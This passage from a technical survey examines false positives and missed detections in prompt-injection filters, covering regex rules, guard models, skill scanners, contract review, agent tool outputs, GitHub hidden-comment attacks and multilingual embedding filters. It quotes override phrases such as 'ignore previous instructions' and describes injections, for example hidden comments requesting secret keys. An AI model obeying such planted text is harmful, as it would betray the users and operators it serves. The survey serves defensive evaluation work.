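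Operators can also limit false alarms in CRS by choosing how many of its four "paranoia levels" of rules to activate. Version 4 of OWASP CRS moved many rules to higher levels, including some with more false positives, so operators at the lowest level should see fewer false alarms but may lose some detections. By default, it also logs requests that score above zero but below the threshold, so operators can see which ones came close.

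Some filters use more than one threshold. The filter in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses the confidence of a pattern match to choose between passing the message with a warning, replacing the matching segment, and blocking the message. A trained classifier alongside the patterns has separate thresholds for warning and blocking. The researchers chose the warning threshold to maximize F1 and the blocking threshold to maximize precision, using a validation set that was 56% attacks. Both measures depend on how common attacks are, so the best thresholds for a service with one attack per thousand messages could be much higher.

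Thresholds chosen this way can also be unstable. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random starting values, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold that works for one version of a filter may therefore not work for the next. Fixed weights like those of CRS don't have this problem, but they aren't derived from data.

### Context words

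Nearby words can change how much a match counts. Google Cloud's *Customizing match likelihood* gives the example of a medical record number made of three digits, one digit and five digits, separated by hyphens. A match on the pattern alone counts as a "possible" finding. If "MRN" or "medical" appears in the ten characters before the number, the finding becomes "very likely". Such a rule can also lower the likelihood.

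This reduces false alarms from other numbers with the same format, but it makes a language-independent pattern depend on English. In a Spanish file that labels the number "historia clínica", the finding remains "possible", so an operator who redacts only "very likely" findings would miss a number that would be redacted in an English file. Format also matters, because the heading "MRN" at the top of a long plain-text table is more than ten characters away from most of the numbers.

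Adding words to a filter's list can reduce false alarms only if those words lower a message's score. Such words can also reduce recall, because they lower the scores of hostile messages that contain them.

### CASCADE's rule engine

CASCADE uses most of these methods together. It checks text on its way to applications that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. Its developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, later audited their own evaluation record by record. The rule engine that they tested on its own works as follows:

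1. It normalizes the text with NFKD, replaces look-alike letters and digits used as letters, and decodes seven encodings, such as Base64 and HTML entities.
2. It creates four views of the text: the original, the normalized version, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lower case.
3. It runs 93 regular expressions on each view. They belong to seven categories. Direct injection accounts for 19 expressions and indirect injection, which is split into a high-risk and a low-risk category, for 22. Another 16 look for jailbreaks, 14 for attempts to extract the system prompt, and 11 each for tool abuse and data exfiltration.
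4. It classifies the text as direct, indirect or hybrid injection, or none, with the help of three groups of words. One group expresses control ("ignore", "bypass"), another names sensitive data ("token", "password"), and the third refers to rules ("policy", "instructions"). Weak signals don't count if the text contains words typical of harmless work, such as "debug", "fix" or "explain".
5. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from the categories that matched and a further 50 signal terms.

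With m for the type of injection and r for the risk score, the decision is:

flag the text if m ≠ none or r > 50.

Because of the "or", the threshold controls only part of the decision. Even if an engineer raised it to 100, the engine would still flag every text it classifies as some type of injection.

All the context words that the paper lists are English, so the engine is more likely to miss attacks in other languages. A Spanish attack, for example, gets no points for Spanish words that mean "ignore" or "bypass". Harmless technical text in other languages can also lose its protection against false alarms, because the sensitive words are often names from code that stay the same in translation, while the everyday verbs that signal harmless use are translated. "Explain why the token expires" contains the sensitive word "token" and the harmless word "explain". The Spanish version, "Explica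 por qué caduca el token", keeps only "token", which Spanish programmers also use.

The size of these effects is unknown because the evaluation has no results by language. Its 5,000 records are mostly English, and 77.4% contain only ASCII characters. More than a hundred have tool descriptions in Turkish. Most of the other non-ASCII records are tests of disguised characters and encodings, or contain typographic characters such as curly quotation marks.

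### One run with two false-positive rates

CASCADE also exists as a larger pipeline, which has its own rule module instead of the engine described above. A semantic stage measures how closely a text resembles 565 reference texts, and a policy stage combines the results of the rule module and the semantic stage into a score. According to the documentation, the policy stage blocks the text at 0.49 or more, refers it to a human from 0.36 up to 0.49, and otherwise allows it. In one version, a language model reviews some of the referrals first.

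Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran all three systems on the same 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless records. They calculated the error rates once counting referrals as positives and once counting only blocks.

| | Standalone rule engine | Pipeline | Pipeline with model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 2,784 | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Referred to a human | 0 | 3,424 | 1,932 |
| Blocked | 2,216 | 51 | 1,543 |
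| FPR, referrals count | 6.05% | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| FPR, only blocks count | 6.05% | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Recall, referrals count | 61.05% | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| Recall, only blocks count | 61.05% | 0.80% | 42.28% |

For the same decisions, the pipeline's FPR is 11.70% if flags count as positives and 1.51% if only blocks do. Pairing the 1.51% FPR with the 94.77% recall would mix these two counting rules and make the filter look better than it is. The choice also matters for other filters with intermediate results. In the A-VIP test, for example, the comparison regexes caught 79% of attacks if flags count but 42% if only blocks do.

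Neither convention measures how much work the pipeline creates for human reviewers. The pipeline referred 68.5% of all records to them, partly because most of the records were attacks. It referred 155 of the harmless records, or 10.2%. If 1 message in 1,000 were hostile and the rest resembled these harmless records, reviewers would receive about 103,000 of every million messages.

The two pipelines have identical error rates if referrals count as flags, but the second refers far fewer messages. The second pipeline's language model changed 1,492 referrals to blocks, 49 of them wrongly, and took an average of 2.5 seconds per reviewed text. The policy stage accepted none of the model's 93 suggestions to allow a text, so the review could not reduce the false positive rate of 11.70%.

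All 23 wrongly blocked records behind the 1.51% rate came from a guard meant to check the model's answers for leaked passwords and keys. The test had no answers, so the pipeline gave the guard the first 100 characters of each input instead. The guard blocked harmless texts that contained words such as "password", including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The lower of the two rates therefore measures false alarms from a keyword filter applied to the wrong text and has little to do with the stages that were supposed to make the decision.

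On its own, the pipeline's rule module would have flagged 83.5% of the malicious records and 52.7% of the harmless ones, whereas the standalone engine had a false positive rate of 6.05%. The pipeline's later stages cleared 750 of the module's 801 false alarms and added 127 new ones. The standalone engine's rate therefore can't serve as a measure of the pipeline's rules, and comparing the engine with the full pipeline doesn't isolate what the semantic stage contributes.

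The pipeline also lost the repeatability that makes lexical filters easy to audit. With its documented blocking threshold, it blocked 24 of the first 48 records and none afterwards, because a calibration component supplied different thresholds during a warm-up period. When twelve malicious texts it had blocked early in the run appeared again, it referred the identical copies to a human.

### Wrappers that give away the label

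Of the 5,000 records, 3,281 (65.6%) consist of a text wrapped in fixed wording that imitates an exchange with a tool. The wrapped text almost always also appears in the collection by itself, so most of the records are not separate texts. There are only five wrappers. Four appear only around malicious texts and contain suspicious phrases of their own, such as a reference to a "hidden instruction". The fifth is neutral and appears only around harmless texts.

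A program could therefore recognize many attacks by their wrappers alone. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tried a rule that flags a record if it begins with one of the four malicious wrappers. Its recall was 72.8%, with no false alarms. The standalone engine, which uses 93 expressions, had lower recall and raised some false alarms.

Many texts appear both with and without a wrapper, so the researchers could compare decisions on the same text in both forms. The table shows the share of texts that each system flagged, counting referrals as flags.

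| | Harmless, alone | Harmless, wrapped | Malicious, alone | Malicious, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone rule engine | 5.8% | 5.8% | 42.6% | 67.6% |
| Pipeline's rule module | 6.0% | 100% | 43.6% | 97.8% |
| Whole pipeline | 21.2% | 3.2% | 86.0% | 98.0% |

Wrapping the texts reduced the whole pipeline's FPR from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised its detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0%. The texts inside were the same, so the wrapper must have caused the difference. The standalone engine's FPR did not change, but its recall rose because the malicious wrappers contain phrases that its patterns match.

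Part of the pipeline's improvement comes from the misplaced guard. The guard reads only 100 characters and the harmless wrapper is 96 characters long, so the guard checked almost none of the text inside. This explains why 22 of the 139 false alarms disappeared. In the other 117 cases, the wrapper affected the stages that were supposed to judge the content.

These results mean the test partly measures format instead of content. In the wrapped records, the format always agrees with the correct label, so a filter that only recognizes the wrapper can score as well as one that classifies the text by its content. The collection contains no harmless text in a malicious wrapper and no attack in the harmless one, which are the only cases where the two filters would perform differently.

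The overall rate also depends on how many wrapped records the collection contains. If w is the wrapped share of the harmless records, the pipeline's FPR is

3.2% × w + 19.9% × (1 − w).

The 19.9% is the FPR for all harmless records without a wrapper, including some that have no wrapped copy. With the actual 49% of harmless records wrapped, the formula gives the reported FPR of 11.7%. If 90% were wrapped, the same pipeline would have an FPR of about 4.9%. On distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline had an FPR of 21.1% and a recall of 85.8%, compared with 6.0% and 43.5% for the standalone engine.

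Even those figures may be optimistic, because the developers used the same collection to build the system. Of the distinct reference texts in the semantic stage, 73% also appear in the test. Among malicious texts without wrappers, the pipeline caught 92.4% of those that were also reference texts and 83.2% of the rest. Because of copying among the records, the 5,000 records contain at most 1,286 independent groups of related texts, so they can't be counted as 5,000 separate observations when calculating confidence intervals or applying the rule of three.

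### Format and origin in other tests

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar problem across 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts. Several contained only attacks or only harmless text, so recognizing which collection a prompt came from was enough to label it. A classifier that used a language model's internal features identified the source collection with 96.6% accuracy.

He then trained attack detectors on all the collections except one and tested them on the one he had left out. For four language models, the AUC, which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower than in ordinary tests. Removing the features he identified as shortcuts hardly changed the results, so he does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. Although these detectors were trained, an engineer can overfit a list of regexes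 to a collection in much the same way, by adding patterns until the list catches the collection's attacks.

A wrapper can also make a filter look worse. Shire and Kim placed harmless prompts about security and related topics in JSON, padded them with other text or added an official-sounding prefix. Three trained detectors wrongly flagged 78% to 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% to 47% of the larger set the prompts came from. The effect of a format depends on what the detector has learned to associate with it.

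Putting every text, hostile or harmless, in the same set of neutral wrappers would avoid the problem in CASCADE's test, because the format could not reveal the label. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend reporting a baseline that uses only the wrapper, and separate results for texts without a wrapper.

Multilingual tests need the same precaution. If the hostile Hindi texts are translations of English attacks and the harmless ones come from Hindi websites, a filter can score well by recognizing translated text. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) avoided this difference in a test with English and Bangla by machine-translating both the attacks and the harmless documents around them. A simple classifier based on the frequency of short character strings still reached an F1 of 0.77, even though the attack categories in training and testing were different. The researchers suspect that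 the synthetic templates left recognizable traces.

The F1 score is hard to interpret in that test. An English-only detector that flagged every text scored 0.83, higher than the character-based classifier. Its precision of 71.4% was the share of attacks in the test set.

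## False positives on contracts, code, tool outputs and other structured text

The wrappers that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found in CASCADE's test were artificial, but many ordinary documents also have fixed wording and layout. Some of these features resemble the patterns that filters search for, as in the numbered tutorials that A-VIP's scanner wrongly flagged.

### Why legitimate text resembles an attack

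| Text | Ordinary content | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | "This Agreement supersedes all prior agreements" | an order to disregard earlier instructions |
| Manual | numbered steps in the imperative | a dangerous procedure |
| Tool output | keys such as "role" and "message" | a forged role label |
| Configuration file | a comment that says to ignore a folder | an order to ignore something |
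| Security report | a quoted attack | the attack itself |

A narrower pattern can prevent some of these false positives. For example, a pattern that matches only the full phrase "ignore previous instructions" would not flag the contract clause, which shares just a few words with an attack. But a pattern that catches an attack also matches a security report that quotes it. To tell the two apart, a filter needs evidence from outside the matching string, such as who wrote the text.

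Users also type such phrases for harmless reasons. In one harmless prompt from *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), an employee tells a chatbot to ignore all earlier prompts except the first, then asks whether a taxi ride to work counts as an expense. Another contains a list of files for the version-control program Git to skip, with comments such as "Ignore the reports folder".

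Security vocabulary makes false positives more likely. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested language models trained to resist prompt injection on 61 harmless texts. Models trained with one method, SecAlign, refused 3.3% to 6.7% of texts that used words like "ignore" or "bypass" in a general context, but 45% to 65% of texts that combined such words with security terms. For example, they would follow advice to override a timeout setting, but not advice to bypass certificate checks while developing software. A scoring filter that adds points when such words occur near security terms relies on the same combination.

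### Contracts

A company that uses AI to review contracts has to process text written by the other side, which may have a reason to mislead the reviewer. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, measured how well filters handle such text. The researchers work at the contract-review company Ivo. They used 683 commercial contracts from the company's service and CUAD, a public collection of 510 contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. All the contracts are in English.

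The researchers compared eleven trained guards with five regexes, which they wrote before running any filter on the contracts. The regexes match commands to ignore, disregard, forget, override or not follow earlier instructions. The researchers split each contract into chunks, usually of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), and counted the contract as flagged if the filter flagged any chunk.

To measure recall, they inserted nine attacks into 60 contracts from each collection. Each attack is designed to distort the AI's answer to a question about the contract, such as whether the supplier guarantees a level of service. The table shows each guard's recall with its threshold set to allow a false-positive rate of 1%, but the false-positive rates are for the guards' default thresholds.

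| Filter | FPR, private contracts | FPR, CUAD | Recall, private contracts | Recall, CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five regexes | 0.29% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small version | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large version | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0% | 2.0% |
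| deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0% | 3.0% |

Two guards flagged every contract in CUAD, a false-positive rate of 100%. The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 92.39%, which is the maximum for the private contracts only.

The regexes wrongly flagged only two of 1,193 contracts because they are narrow, which also explains their low recall. They caught two of nine attacks (22.2%), and exactly two of the nine begin with the standard command to ignore all previous instructions. Most of the others imitate software messages, drafting notes or contract clauses. If 1 contract in 1,000 contained an attack like these, the regexes' precision on the private contracts would be about 7%. The true share of contracts containing attacks may be much lower, since Heimann and colleagues know of few documented attacks on contract review.

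The rates near 100% are weak evidence about contracts in particular, because the deepset and DistilBERT guards gave high scores to almost every passage of more than about 20 tokens and would probably flag most long documents. ProtectAI v2's result is more informative because its predecessor flagged only 0.59% of the private contracts.

Longer documents also have a higher FPR, because each additional chunk, like each additional pattern, is another chance for a false match. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of chunks, independently of each other, it would flag about 12% of harmless contracts with 13 chunks, the median length, and about 78% of those with 152 chunks, the length of the longest CUAD contract. Companies with long contracts would therefore face more false alarms than companies with short ones, even if their contracts posed no greater risk.

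Legal vocabulary can also cause false positives in a classifier that relies on the frequency of words and word pairs. In tests by Shire and Kim, such a classifier wrongly flagged 25.2% of 250 texts from European Court of Human Rights cases, but none of 250 medical texts. The five regexes avoid this problem because they match whole commands rather than adding up evidence from individual words.

### Varying the wording while holding the function fixed

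Heimann and colleagues then tested whether guards respond to what an instruction asks for or to how it is worded. They combined five factors into 6 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 504 sentences:

- **Function:** five hostile requests, such as omitting a finding or reporting it as false, and one harmless request.
- **Addressee:** "you" or any AI system reviewing the agreement.
- **Verb:** "must" or the more legal "shall".
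- **Opening:** none, the standard command to ignore previous instructions, or "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof".
- **Topic:** seven subjects that contracts cover.

They compared how often each guard flagged the hostile and the harmless requests. A guard that responds only to function would have a difference of 100 percentage points. The best of the eleven, Wolf Defender, reached 27.9 points, and the others were between −4.3 and 13.6. Eight guards scored the plain sentences low enough to leave room for an increase. Adding the command to ignore previous instructions raised their average scores by 0.46 to 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale. The legal opening had a similar effect only on ProtectAI v2.

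A regex for the "ignore" command would match the sentences that begin with it, which are a third of the hostile sentences (140 of 420) and a third of the harmless ones (28 of 84), so the difference would be zero. Its low FPR on real contracts therefore depends on harmless contracts not using that command, rather than on any ability to recognize what a sentence asks for.

More than half of the guards gave a clause a lower score when it named an AI system as its addressee. One would expect a higher score, because a clause addressed to an AI reviewer is more suspicious than one addressed to a person.

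The researchers also prompted two language models to judge whether an excerpt tries to manipulate an automated reader. The difference was 94.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers added a harmless request for AI reviewers to mention the contract's effective date, Haiku flagged over 80% of the contracts and Opus flagged none. Sending only the excerpts that Haiku flagged to Opus removed these false alarms and cost about 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. This combination detected 90% of the attacks that the guards are meant to detect.

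The paper reports a false positive rate of 1.67% on the private contracts and 5.00% on CUAD for Haiku, and zero on both for Opus. Haiku's rates can't come from all 683 private contracts and all 510 CUAD contracts, because no whole number of contracts gives those percentages. They match one and three out of 60, the number of contracts used for the attacks. If the researchers tested Opus on the same 60 contracts per collection, its true rate on either could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three.

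### Tool outputs

Some detectors flag tool outputs more often than prose, even though these outputs often contain no instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen trained detectors on outputs from two benchmarks for AI agents. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and returns most data in YAML. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and returns JSON.

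AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attacks, so all the outputs were harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. He also collected 7,504 excerpts from web pages, business emails and the README files that introduce software projects.

The false-positive rate of ProtectAI v2 depended heavily on the type of text:

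| Harmless text | Flagged by ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.5% |
| Emails | 1.2% |
| READMEs | 9.8% |
| AgentDojo outputs | 30.1% |
| τ-bench outputs | 66.9% |

In an agent that stops whenever this detector flags an output, the detector would have blocked 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks and 80.3% of the τ-bench tasks, although a test on web pages would have suggested that it was safe to deploy. These shares are higher than the false-positive rates because an agent usually calls several tools per task, and one false alarm stops it. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs and gave the maximum score to a message confirming only that a password had been updated.

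By contrast, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of the outputs on either AgentDojo or τ-bench. Detectors with a high false positive rate on one benchmark tended to have a high rate on the other, so operators can learn something from testing on similar outputs. However, both benchmarks are simulations, and real outputs are often longer and less regular.

Liu also changed how the detectors received the text. He stripped markup such as HTML tables, badges and links from READMEs, and removed the YAML keys from AgentDojo outputs, leaving only the values. The detector Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, so Liu labeled the outputs as tool results instead of "other".

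| Change | Detector | Text | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip markup | PIGuard | READMEs | 24.6% | 5.6% |
| Strip markup | ProtectAI v2 | READMEs | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Remove keys | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Declare the source | Sheltron | AgentDojo | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Declare the source | Sheltron | τ-bench | 85.6% | 4.4% |

The third row starts from 20.0% rather than 29.5% because it uses a different set of AgentDojo outputs, some of which contain attacks. Removing the keys left PIGuard's recall on those attacks almost unchanged, at 74.3% compared with 73.1%.

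Removing the keys made the detectors less disruptive, but a false-positive rate of 6.7% is still too high for an agent that reads many outputs. When Liu raised the thresholds until only 1% of harmless outputs were flagged, PIGuard caught 3.0% of the attacks and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%, even with the keys removed. A few harmless outputs evidently scored higher than most of the attacks, so no threshold could catch most attacks without also flagging those outputs.

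### Code and agent skills

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent a new ability, such as using an online service. Marketplaces and users scan them for malicious content before installation. Many of the scanners they use are lexical.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, examined the false alarms of a regex-based scanner. One of the scanner's rules flags any call to a function named "compile", because programs can use such a function to run hidden code. The rule also flags the standard Python command for preparing a regular expression. The scanner treats documentation and test files like working code, so it reported an example request in a manual as an exposed password and a made-up key in a test as a leak. The paper estimates the scanner's precision at no more than 1.1%, even if it found every malicious skill.

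*SkillGate* (2026) compared scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files. ClawVet, a pattern-based scanner, flagged about half of them, often at a severity that would block installation. The paper attributes this to security vocabulary in ordinary documentation. SkillGate's own detector, which adds a step to judge suspicious passages in context, wrongly flagged 17 files on average (1.13%).

Trained guards can also react to the form of code. *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrote the steps an agent plans to take as shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) or Python code, without changing what the steps do. On harmless AgentDojo steps, the shell version raised the FPR of the guard TS-Guard from 7.8% to 29%. The Python version added only 5.3 points, so most of the increase came from the appearance of shell commands in particular. The shell version raised the FPR of three other specialized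 guards by 27 to 47 points, and that of Claude Sonnet 5, a general language model, by 2.5 points.

### Keywords and hidden text on GitHub

GitHub, a site where people develop software together, contains both attacks on AI agents and many conversations about such attacks. AI agents now read problem reports (issues) and proposed code changes (pull requests) there, and anyone with an account can write them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) first used keywords to look for instructions aimed at these agents. They generated 3,721 phrases, much as Khodayari and colleagues did for web pages, and searched for them in a month of issues, pull requests and comments. They had 123 candidates left after removing the output of AI review tools and text by project owners.

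Manual review found that 116 of them, or 94.3%, were false alarms:

| Reason for the match | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Coincidental English, such as "return exactly" | 53 |
| Vulnerability reports and security discussions that quote attacks | 29 |
| Tests of filters and injection detectors | 12 |
| Notices against AI, checklists and games | 22 |

The precision was 5.7%, compared with about 30% for the similar list that Khodayari and colleagues used on ordinary page text. The paper's conclusion describes all 116 false positives as people discussing, quoting or testing prompt injection, but according to the breakdown this applies to only 41. Coincidental wording was the largest cause, so a narrower list would have avoided some of the false positives, though not those caused by quoted attacks.

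Nakibly and Babo then searched for hidden text instead. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in the source of a page, but an agent that reads the source receives them. This method does not depend on wording or language. The census covered about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from the year up to September 2026, and narrowed them down in five steps:

1. A program extracted the HTML comments and removed known markers left by software tools. Hidden text remained in 4,902,477 items, or 3.4%.
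2. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these as possibly aimed at AI agents.
3. A stronger model kept 13,141.
4. A comparison with the projects' own forms removed 7,890 items, or 60% of those left. GitHub copies the hidden guidance in such a form into every issue or pull request that someone creates with it.
5. People reviewed the other 5,251 and confirmed 2,281.

Hidden text alone is a weak signal, since fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the items that contained it had confirmed text meant for an AI agent, and most of that text was not hostile. The language models and manual review ruled out most of the other items.

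| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | an agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | a request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | an order not to edit a section reserved for people |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | a fake update that asks for secret keys |

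Even a filter that flagged all 2,281 items with AI-directed commands and nothing else would raise mostly false alarms, because only 43 of those items were attacks. The stronger language model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32.

Whether a command is hostile often depends on who wrote it and whose agent reads it. An instruction to skip a check may be legitimate when a project gives it to its own agent, but is an attack when it comes from a stranger. Nakibly and Babo therefore defined attacks by their victim, but a lexical filter normally lacks that information.

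### Allowlists

An allowlist exempts certain texts, authors or findings from a filter. One example is the census's comparison of hidden passages with project forms, which removed more false findings than the later manual review. A hidden passage counted as a copy if it differed from a form only in case, punctuation and spacing, or was sufficiently similar to it. Exempting similar passages would be risky in a filter, because a copied form with a few added words could also count as similar. A filter would have to exempt only the words that match and scan the rest. The allowlist would also need an update whenever a project changes a form.

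Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering hidden text by author, keeping what a project's members and bots write and removing what outsiders write. In their data, this would have removed 30 of the 43 attacks. The other 13 came from project owners' accounts. Eleven of these were issues in which one person told any agent working on his projects to follow his account and promote the projects. An allowlist of project members can therefore protect the project's own agents from outsiders, but it can't protect visitors' agents from the owners.

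Ignoring a type of finding to avoid false positives also means missing real threats of that type. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, in which a scanner reported at least one critical finding for 11. Eight of the 11 openly declare that they need a key for an online service, and the project's documentation lists skills that read their own key as a known cause of false alarms. Switching off the rule would remove these alarms, but it would also let through a malicious skill that reads a key to steal it. The project instead asks readers to check each finding against the skill before acting on it.

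### Declared input types

If an application labels a text as a contract, a README or a tool result, the filter can use patterns suited to that type. A filter for contracts could keep the five regexes and leave out patterns for "shall" or numbered clauses. The application has to supply the label, because an attacker could write a false one in the text.

At an FPR of 1%, labeling outputs as tool results raised Sheltron's recall on τ-bench from 92.3% to 95.2% but lowered it on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%. When Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, its default FPR on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so its training may not have prepared it for such input.

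Separate lists also require more tests, since contracts, support tickets and JSON in three languages make nine combinations. Mixed inputs, such as an email with a contract pasted into it, do not fit any single type.

### Parsing before matching

A filter can avoid matching keys, tags and other formatting by parsing structured text first and checking only the parts that matter, such as the values in a JSON object. However, this can also remove useful evidence. In a medical record, the key may be the only indication that the value is a patient number, so a rule that relies on context words could miss it.

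Parsing can change what a detector catches even if no hostile text is lost. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on the same web pages in HTML, in Markdown (a simpler text format) and as the outline browsers give to screen readers. Recall was 13.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on Markdown, although the Markdown version contained the full attack. Of the attacks the language model GPT-OSS detected, it flagged 18.5% in only one of the three versions. Running a detector on all three would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

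The greater danger is that the filter and the model receive different texts. If a parser drops HTML comments before matching and the gateway then forwards the original page, the filter never checks the comments that the model reads. The gateway can avoid this by forwarding the parsed version. Nakibly and Babo simulated this fix with their 43 attacks and five language models. One small, fast model followed 8 of the attacks in the original text and none after they removed the comments. The other four models followed none in either version. Removing all HTML comments would also have deleted the other 2,238 confirmed items, including the notes that projects use to run their own agents.

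### Recording before blocking

Recording a match instead of blocking the text doesn't change the false positive rate, but it makes each false alarm less disruptive. Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard for contracts alert a lawyer instead of blocking the review, since a person can dismiss a false alarm in context. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because most alerts are wrong. On the 683 private contracts, the DistilBERT guard would have sent lawyers 631 false alerts, while the five regexes would have sent two.

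Reviewers need to know why a filter raised an alert. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) recommends checking that flagged content shows the suspected behaviour rather than just matching a keyword. It also advises treating parts of a skill that a scanner could not inspect as uncertain, not malicious. Reviewers can resolve an alert faster if it distinguishes these cases than if it gives only a score.

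Recording a match without blocking it gives no immediate protection. This is a bigger problem for an agent that can run commands than for a contract that a lawyer will read before anyone signs it, because the agent may have sent a secret key to an attacker before anyone opens the log.

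## Whether learned classifiers and translation close the gaps

Recording, parsing and allowlists reduce the harm from false alarms, but they don't help a filter catch attacks in wording or languages its patterns don't cover. Developers usually try to close that gap by using multilingual embeddings to compare texts by meaning, training a guard model, or translating everything into English before screening it.

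The three methods differ in how they process the harmless request "Explica por qué caduca el token", whose protective context word, "explica", is missed by CASCADE's English lists. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers that should resemble the list for "Explain why the token expires", and the filter checks whether those numbers are close to those of any known attack. A guard model, trained on labelled examples, estimates directly from the Spanish whether the request is hostile. A translation step turns the request into English, where the existing filter finds the word "explain".

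### Comparing meanings instead of strings

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built an embedding filter from English attacks only. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers collected 13,811 English attack prompts, which they call a codebook.
2. An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector c of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1.
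3. It converts each incoming text x into a vector f(x) in the same way and calculates its similarity to every vector in the codebook C. The highest similarity is the score: s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all c in C.
4. The filter blocks the text if s(x) reaches a threshold.

The test of the filter in other languages used four English test sets, machine-translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic by two translation programs. The table shows recall at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% or less, and the AUC, which is 0.5 for a filter that does no better than chance.

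| Test set | Recall, English | Recall, translated | AUC, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% | 0.77–0.83 |
| Standard attack templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% | 0.85–0.99 |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% | 0.62–0.70 |
| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe text | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% | 0.59–0.63 |

Translating the standard templates lowered recall by 4 to 13 percentage points, a modest loss for a filter with no examples in the target languages. On Aegis, English had the lowest recall, but the gap between languages was small because the filter misses almost everything in all of them. Recall may be low there partly because Aegis covers unsafe content in general, while the codebook contains attacks on language models.

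A larger codebook doesn't solve this. Because the score is a maximum, adding an entry can never lower it, just as adding a pattern can never remove a match. On the first test set, using the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it raised English recall from 94.8% to 98.1%, but also raised the FPR from 63.2% to 80.1%.

Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, intended to keep the FPR near 1%. On the first test set, however, a higher threshold of 0.725 flagged 28.4% of the harmless English prompts, so 0.66 must flag at least that many. A high FPR also affects their most impressive result, a 96.2% reduction in successful attacks when the filter screened that test set for three language models. In one of the Russian tests, the published rates imply that only 8 of 500 attacks passed the filter. This recall of 98.4% is far above the roughly 22% in the table,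 so the filter must have run with a much lower threshold and a higher FPR.

An embedding filter can also check whether a question is on topic. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) built one for a Japanese chatbot about export controls, to stop people from using the paid model behind it for other purposes. They averaged the embeddings of 86 relevant Japanese questions, and the filter refuses any question too far from this average, or centroid. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine (SVM) to separate the relevant questions from 86 irrelevant ones.

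They then translated 34 irrelevant questions into English and ran the Japanese filters on them. Depending on the embedding model, the centroid filter refused 79% to 100% of the questions and the SVM refused 97% to 100%. These rates don't show that the filters can identify relevant questions in English, because the researchers tested only irrelevant ones, and a filter that refused all English text would also score 100%. It is plausible that the filters refused English text regardless of topic, since one of the perfect scores came from an embedding model for Japanese only. By the rule of three, a filter that refused all 34 could still miss up to about 9% of similar questions.

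Embeddings also remain sensitive to individual words. When Rzepka and colleagues put export-control terms in front of 336 irrelevant Japanese questions, the SVM with the largest embedding model refused 98% of them with one added term but 51% with five. The centroid filter with the same model refused at least 98% throughout, but with another embedding model its refusal rate fell to 9%.

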